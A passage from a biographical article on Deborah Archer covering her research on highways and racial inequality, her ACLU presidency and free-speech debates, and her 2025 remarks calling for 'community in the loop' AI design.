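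Miami is more ambiguous because business leaders there wanted both to remove Black residents and to make money from the land. Archer's three detailed examples are all Southern cities with a history of racial zoning, so they can't show how common such intentions were elsewhere. García's account of New York fits neither explanation neatly. Robert Moses, who ran the city's major public works for decades, rejected a route for the Cross Bronx Expressway that would have displaced fewer families by crossing industrial land. His biographer Robert Caro never found a clear reason.

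Cost was not racially neutral either. Birmingham had confined Black residents to areas near heavy industry and flood zones, and federal housing policy denied government-backed mortgages to neighbourhoods with even one Black family. Both practices would have lowered land prices there, so a planner who chose the cheapest route was partly relying on the results of earlier discrimination. García's explanation therefore weakens Archer's claim about motive but supports her broader argument that a neutral rule can continue the effects of a racist one.

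### Why residents rarely win

Motive matters in court because residents who challenge a highway usually have to prove intent. Alexander v. Sandoval, a 2001 Supreme Court ruling, limits private suits under Title VI, the basis of the Sandridge complaint. Martha Sandoval had sued Alabama for giving its driving test only in English, relying on federal regulations under Title VI that prohibited disparate impact. The Court held, five to four, that private plaintiffs could not enforce those regulations. Residents who can't prove intent therefore depend on an agency to act, and Archer points out that courts seldom review an agency's failure to do so.

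Proving discriminatory intent is very difficult. In Nashville, Interstate 40 took 650 homes and 27 apartment buildings and split a Black business district in two. Residents sued in the 1960s, but the judges ruled that routing highways was a job for the executive branch, despite what Archer considers substantial evidence of discrimination. In 2018 a federal court in Pennsylvania found no plausible evidence of intent in a dispute over demolishing a viaduct in a Black community in Erie.

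Archer has two further objections to relying on lawsuits. The first is that lawsuits usually come after officials have chosen a route, when a project is hard to stop, and residents must pay for the case and prove it. The second is that courts tend to treat present conditions as a fair starting point. If a state rebuilds a highway where it already stands, the new project may seem to do little harm because the old one has already destroyed the neighbourhood.

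She therefore proposes requiring governments to conduct racial equity impact studies, which would assess how a project would affect racial groups before construction began. Officials would examine who would be harmed and who would benefit, involve residents in the decision, and consider how to repair earlier damage. Governments already do something similar in other fields. Since 2008 Iowa has required an assessment of how proposed criminal laws would affect minorities, and Seattle gives officials a set of questions to work through when they plan policies and budgets.

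Such a study could bring out losses that planners now overlook. A highway project in Houston will take 1,067 apartments, 168 houses and four places of worship, and García observes that planners still have no way to count what a congregation loses along with its building. In *Tear It All Down*, a review of Archer's article, Schindler (2020) argues that existing law is probably inadequate and that the studies might succeed where it fails. Schindler's caution seems right, because officials can study a harm and then go ahead anyway. Federal environmental law already requires agencies to examine the damage a project would do, without requiring them to choose the least damaging option.

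García also raises a problem for Archer's proposal. After protesters stopped urban highways in several cities, Congress required more planning and public participation. People now use those procedures to block apartment buildings and bus lanes. Opponents of a project that would benefit Black residents could similarly delay construction by challenging the quality of its racial impact study.

### *Dividing Lines* and community equity

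Archer's book *Dividing Lines*, which Norton published in April 2025, extends the argument from highways to street layouts and public transport. Kirkus Reviews calls the book's subject an "oft-told story". That is a fair description of the history, and Archer says that historians had long written about the highways. Her main contribution is to ask what the law could do about them.

The book's themes also come from her clinic. *Dividing Lines and the Infrastructure of Racial Inequality* (Archer, 2025) begins with Amira Johnson, a nine-year-old who wrote to South Carolina's transportation department in 2019 to try to save her great-grandmother's house. The house had been in the family for generations and was in Sandridge, where Archer's students later helped residents.

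When a state takes a house for a road, it must pay the owner the market price. It does not have to pay for what the neighbours have built up together, such as a congregation, a group of regular customers or shared childcare. In *Defending Home*, Archer and Joseph Schottenfeld, an NAACP lawyer who teaches in her clinic, use the term "community equity" for the idea that the law should protect the shared value residents have created in a neighbourhood, as well as individual property rights. It is hard to decide who may speak for a community and how much its shared value is worth, especially when some residents would rather sell.

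Archer directs NYU's Community Equity Initiative, which brings together people who work on such questions. NYU School of Law also lists her as faculty director of a Community Equity Lab, apparently the same venture. Its affiliated faculty include specialists in business transactions, contract law, immigration and policing. It also has student fellows and research scholars, including Schottenfeld.

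In December 2021 Archer appeared as an expert witness before California's task force on reparations for African Americans. The CV she gave the task force lists a forthcoming essay, *Reparations and the Right to Return*. In her highways article, she had already called for "community reparations" as part of rebuilding.

### Federal changes in 2025 and 2026

The federal government has since withdrawn much of the support that her remedies relied on. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. In December the Justice Department removed the disparate-impact provisions from its Title VI regulations. Because of Sandoval, residents can't take such claims to court themselves, so a complaint like the one from Sandridge is unlikely to succeed if the agency that receives it won't investigate.

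The Fair Housing Act gives tenants more protection because they can bring disparate-impact claims without an agency's help. The Supreme Court based its 2015 decision on the Act itself, which a president can't change by executive order. Segregative-effects claims are less secure because they rest on appeals court decisions and a HUD regulation that the department proposed to repeal in January 2026. Archer wrote in 2019 that courts owed the regulation substantial deference, but the Supreme Court largely ended that kind of deference to agencies in 2024.

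States and cities can still require racial equity impact studies without federal permission, but there is now less federal money for acting on the results. A city that decides to remove a highway may have to pay much more of the cost itself. In 2021 Congress set aside $1 billion over five years to reconnect neighbourhoods divided by highways and other infrastructure, and in 2022 it added about $3 billion for a related programme. In July 2025 it took back the uncommitted money from the second programme.

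## President of the ACLU from 2021

Archer has been president of the ACLU throughout its court challenges to many of the second Trump administration's policies. As president, she leads the board, which decides what the ACLU stands for, while an executive director runs the staff who bring the cases.

### What the president does

The president chairs the ACLU's national board and its executive committee. These bodies develop policy and oversee the organisation's finances, according to the ACLU's biography of Archer. The board also oversees relations with the affiliates, which are mostly state-level organisations with their own boards and lawyers.

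Archer told Herman, in the conversation Carmichael published, that the ACLU's board, unlike many similar boards, decides the organisation's position on every civil-rights and civil-liberties issue. The board has to agree before the ACLU takes a side on reparations, gun rights or the filibuster (the Senate practice that lets a minority block a bill). The president has a lot of influence over the board's debates but can't settle them alone, because the board has 69 members.

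Archer is also a public spokesperson. Her CV lists more than 20 talks and panels in 2021, including one at Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. It also lists an article in The New York Times that August. She kept her professorship at NYU when she became ACLU president.

Anthony Romero, the executive director, had held that job for more than 19 years when Archer became president. He manages the staff and daily work. Archer described her role as working with him to keep that work in line with the board's policies and priorities.

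### From board member to president

Archer joined the ACLU's board in 2009, eleven years after her fellowship there ended. Herman, who had become president in 2008, made Archer the national affiliate equity officer in one of her first decisions. The job was to help affiliates recruit from a wider range of people. Herman recalled persuading Archer by asking what hope there was for the rest of the country if the ACLU couldn't get this right.

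Archer saw affiliates' preference for candidates with ACLU experience and connections as the main obstacle to recruiting diverse candidates. The preference is race-neutral on its face, but if most people inside an organisation are white, most people with inside experience will be white too. Her scholarship examines similar problems, in which neutral rules preserve the effects of earlier exclusion. She also had to argue with people who thought that seeking diverse candidates meant lowering standards, and she said it took years to change their minds.

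In 2017 Archer became a general counsel to the board and a member of its executive committee. The board elected her president at an online meeting on 30 January 2021. The organisation's nearly two million members don't vote for the president directly. According to the ACLU's announcement, affiliate boards choose 51 of the national board's 69 members, and all the affiliate and national board members together elect the other 18. Many of the affiliates' representatives would have known Archer from her years as equity officer.

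Archer was the ACLU's eighth president since 1920 and the first Black person to hold the post, the AP reported. She told Herman that she understood why this drew attention. She had felt connected to the ACLU since the 1990s but knew that many people of colour had not, and she hoped her election would show them that the organisation represented them and cared about their concerns. Her work on race had long attracted hostile emails, but nothing like those she received as president.

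By Archer's account, people of colour made up 60% of the ACLU's national board and 40% of its affiliates' executive directors in 2021. She avoided claiming that the ACLU had got everything right, and she distinguished having a diverse staff from treating everyone on it fairly. The figures describe the organisation she took over, and she gave no earlier ones for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much changed while she was equity officer.

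### Free speech and racial justice

Four months after the election, The New York Times published a long report on whether the ACLU was abandoning free speech for progressive causes. *Once a Bastion of Free Speech* (Powell, 2021) began with David Goldberger, a Jewish lawyer who in the 1970s had defended the right of neo-Nazis to march in Skokie, Illinois, where many Holocaust survivors lived. At a lunch in Goldberger's honour in 2017, a law professor argued that the far right's speech did not deserve the ACLU's defence. Goldberger came away thinking that the staff cared more about identifying with their clients and progressive causes than about principle.

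Ira Glasser, a former executive director, made a more practical argument. He told Powell that many organisations fight for racial justice and immigrants' rights, but only the ACLU defends free speech whatever the speaker's views, and that no other group would do this as well if the ACLU stopped.

Powell's best evidence for this concern was staffing. After the 2016 election the ACLU's budget nearly tripled, to more than $300 million, and its number of lawyers doubled, but it still had four who specialised in free speech, the same number as a decade earlier. Powell also found that the annual reports from 2016 to 2019 never used the words "First Amendment" or "free speech". That is weaker evidence, because an annual report shows what an organisation wants donors to notice, which may not match what its lawyers do.

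The critics also objected to guidelines that the ACLU adopted after a far-right rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, in August 2017. The Virginia affiliate had won a court case to keep the rally downtown. A right-wing demonstrator then drove into a crowd of counter-protesters and killed a woman. About 200 ACLU staff later signed a letter saying that the organisation's rigid stance on speech was undermining its work on race. The new guidelines told lawyers to consider, among other things, whether taking a case might harm or offend marginalised groups. Floyd Abrams, a prominent First Amendment lawyer, thought that the last thing a lawyer should consider is which side benefits.

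David Cole, then the ACLU's legal director, had led the committee that wrote the guidelines. His reply appears in *First Amendment News 301*, a newsletter from FIRE, a rival free-speech organisation. He pointed out that the guidelines expressly allow the ACLU to represent white supremacists and suggest ways to limit the damage, such as publicly condemning the client's views or spending any legal fees the ACLU wins on work the client would oppose. Cole added that lawyers have always had to look at what a speaker said to judge whether a claim would succeed. This doesn't fully answer Abrams, because judging whether a claim will succeed is different from judging whether success would upset an ally.

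In her conversation with Herman, Archer replied that freedom and equality are "two sides of the same coin". She argued that the ACLU had often expanded one kind of work in response to events without giving up the rest. It did more on privacy and religious freedom after the attacks of September 11, and more on voting rights after the Supreme Court's Shelby County ruling. She saw its greater attention to race after 2020 in the same way. She also said that people inside the ACLU were having the same argument as its critics, and that this was healthy.

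Archer's examples from 2021 support the idea that free speech and racial equality often coincide as causes. States were passing bills to restrict protest after the demonstrations over George Floyd's murder, and others to limit what people could say about racism. A lawyer who opposed those bills was defending both causes. Nadine Strossen, who was president before Herman, also rejects the idea that the two must compete. Strossen's *The Interdependence of Racial Justice and Free Speech for Racists* extends the argument to speech by racists.

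But Glasser could accept all of this and still object, because Archer's reply doesn't answer the critics' questions. She gives no rule for what the ACLU does when a client's speech is aimed at the people it wants to protect, and she doesn't say how many lawyers it assigns to such cases.

### What later cases show

The New Republic criticised Powell for leaving out a case that was already before the Supreme Court when his report appeared. A Pennsylvania school had suspended a girl from its cheerleading squad for a year over a profane message she posted on a weekend. The ACLU represented her and won 8–1 later that month. The case was important for students, but she was a much easier client to defend than a neo-Nazi.

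NRA v. Vullo was a harder test because the ACLU's client, the National Rifle Association, is the country's best-known gun-rights lobby and most ACLU supporters are on the left. After a gunman killed 17 people at a Florida school in 2018, Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, urged banks and insurers to reconsider doing business with the NRA. The NRA alleged that she had also privately offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped working with gun groups. The ACLU represented the NRA in the Supreme Court despite disagreeing with it about guns.

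In May 2024 the Court ruled unanimously for the NRA, holding that a regulator may criticise an organisation's views but may not use her power over other companies to punish it for those views. Because the case was at an early stage, the justices assumed that the NRA's allegations were true and decided only that its claim could go ahead.

The NRA case is good evidence against the idea that the ACLU now takes only progressive clients. It is weaker evidence of the ACLU's willingness to represent the kind of clients who divided its staff after Charlottesville, because the NRA campaigns for gun rights and does not exist to attack a racial group. The principle was also useful to the ACLU's allies, since a hostile official in another state could put the same pressure on an abortion provider's bank. And one case can't show whether free speech gets a fair share of a budget of hundreds of millions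 of dollars.

The case also provides little information about Archer. Powell reported in 2021 that the ACLU had already sided with the NRA, so the position predates most of her presidency. Cole argued the case in the Supreme Court. Archer chaired the board whose policies allowed him to do so, but there is no public account of her deciding to take the case.

The argument about Skokie has since resurfaced in Indiana. In autumn 2026 four lawyers resigned from the ACLU's affiliate there, including its longtime legal director, Kenneth Falk. Feuer (2026), in *Top Jewish lawyers quit Indiana ACLU amid controversy over new director*, reports that the incoming executive director, Nikkita Oliver, had objected to the ACLU's defence of the Skokie march. Some former staff doubted that Oliver would defend speech regardless of ideology. Oliver called the allegations against them false and welcomed an outside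 review, which the affiliate had begun. Lauren Robel, a retired law professor, became interim legal director on 18 November, according to O'Neal (2026), in *ACLU of Indiana taps IU’s Lauren Robel as interim legal director*. Archer has no reported part in the dispute, but it suggests that the disagreement Powell described was more than a reaction to Charlottesville.

### The second Trump administration

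In 2021 Archer spoke of a "window of opportunity" to expand civil rights, but thought it would soon close. She wanted the ACLU to help the Biden administration design better policies while remaining ready to sue it. By October 2025, when she gave a public address at Smith College, where she is a trustee, she was mostly defending existing rights.

Archer told the audience that this was no time for "moderate responses" to attacks on free speech and due process, according to Solow (2025), in *Lead with Courage*. Much of the speech addressed people who might be tempted to keep quiet. Some institutions had retreated from their inclusion efforts under political pressure, and she argued that this harms democracy as well as the people it excludes. In her view, the communities these institutions abandon have always fought hardest for democracy.

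Archer also said that the ACLU had filed some 200 legal challenges against the administration and had succeeded in 80% of them. During Trump's whole first term it filed 413 lawsuits and other legal actions. If the two counts cover the same kinds of action, the ACLU was going to court more than twice as often as in his first term. The success rate is harder to interpret, because a judge may block a policy for a few months while a case continues, and a higher court may then let the policy take effect.

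The ACLU successfully challenged Trump's January 2025 order on birthright citizenship, which would have denied citizenship to many children born in the United States to parents who were there unlawfully or temporarily. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court held that the order violated the Constitution and federal law. Wofsy (2026), deputy director of the ACLU's Immigrants' Rights Project, announced the result in *Supreme Court Rules to Protect Birthright Citizenship in Landmark Case*. The plaintiffs and staff lawyers like him deserve the credit for the victory. Archer contributes to such cases indirectly, through the board's policies and her public support.

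She was still president in autumn 2026. The ACLU of Arkansas called her president in *Register for "An Evening with Deborah Archer"*, which advertised a talk in Little Rock on 7 October about racial inequality and civil liberties. The ACLU's biography of Romero, written in 2025 judging by its wording, describes him as executive director.

### Remarks on artificial intelligence

Archer has said little in public about AI. In 2021 she mentioned "discriminatory uses of artificial intelligence" in a long list of things the ACLU was fighting. She discussed AI most fully at the ACLU's first AI summit, on 10 July 2025, in a panel with Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation.

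AI developers often promise to keep a "human in the loop", meaning a person who checks what an automated system does. Archer called instead for "community in the loop". She wanted the people with most to lose from a system to help design it, not merely test it at the end, according to Broadband Breakfast's *ACLU Hosts Summit on Potential Pitfalls, Promises of AI* (2025). She suggested community advisory boards and money for local groups that want to influence how companies develop AI. She had made a similar argument about highways, where residents usually get a say only after officials have chosen the route.

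To explain why the timing matters, Archer told a second-hand story about a foundation she did not name. Developers kept approaching it with ideas for AI tools to help poor people budget. Poor people replied that they were already experts at budgeting and would rather have a tool that helped them stretch their government food benefits, or one that got their children to read earlier and more often. If the developers had consulted people only at the testing stage, they might have learned that the budgeting tool was confusing, but they would have been less likely to learn that nobody wanted it.

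She also said that inviting a diverse group of people to work on AI is not enough if they lack the education, resources and networks to do it, according to Mbamalu, the ACLU's chief technology officer, who moderated the panel. Archer had concluded something similar about hiring at the affiliates, where good intentions achieved little until someone changed how the searches worked.

Participation is better at correcting a developer's assumptions than at finding technical faults. Nathan Freed Wessler, an ACLU lawyer on the summit's next panel, described cases in which police relied on a mistaken facial-recognition match and arrested the wrong person, almost always a Black person. Residents could warn a police department about how officers would use such software, or oppose buying it. But they could not learn from their own experience how often it misidentifies people of different races. Someone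 would have to test it on a large set of faces and publish the results.

An advisory board also cannot make anyone follow its advice. Archer knew this from New York's police-complaints board, whose recommendations the commissioner could reject. Paying community groups would help them take part, though a group may hesitate to criticise the products of a developer whose money it relies on. Cody Venzke, who works on policy for the ACLU, told the summit that the organisation wanted a federal law setting minimum protections that states could strengthen. Such a law would give people rights they could enforce even if nobody had consulted them. The published accounts of Archer's panel do not quote her on legislation, and they include no example of a system that improved because residents helped design it.

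The ACLU has since organised a second summit, on AI and democracy. As of 2 December 2026, the ACLU's *Civil Rights in the Digital Age* (2026) page did not list Archer as a speaker.
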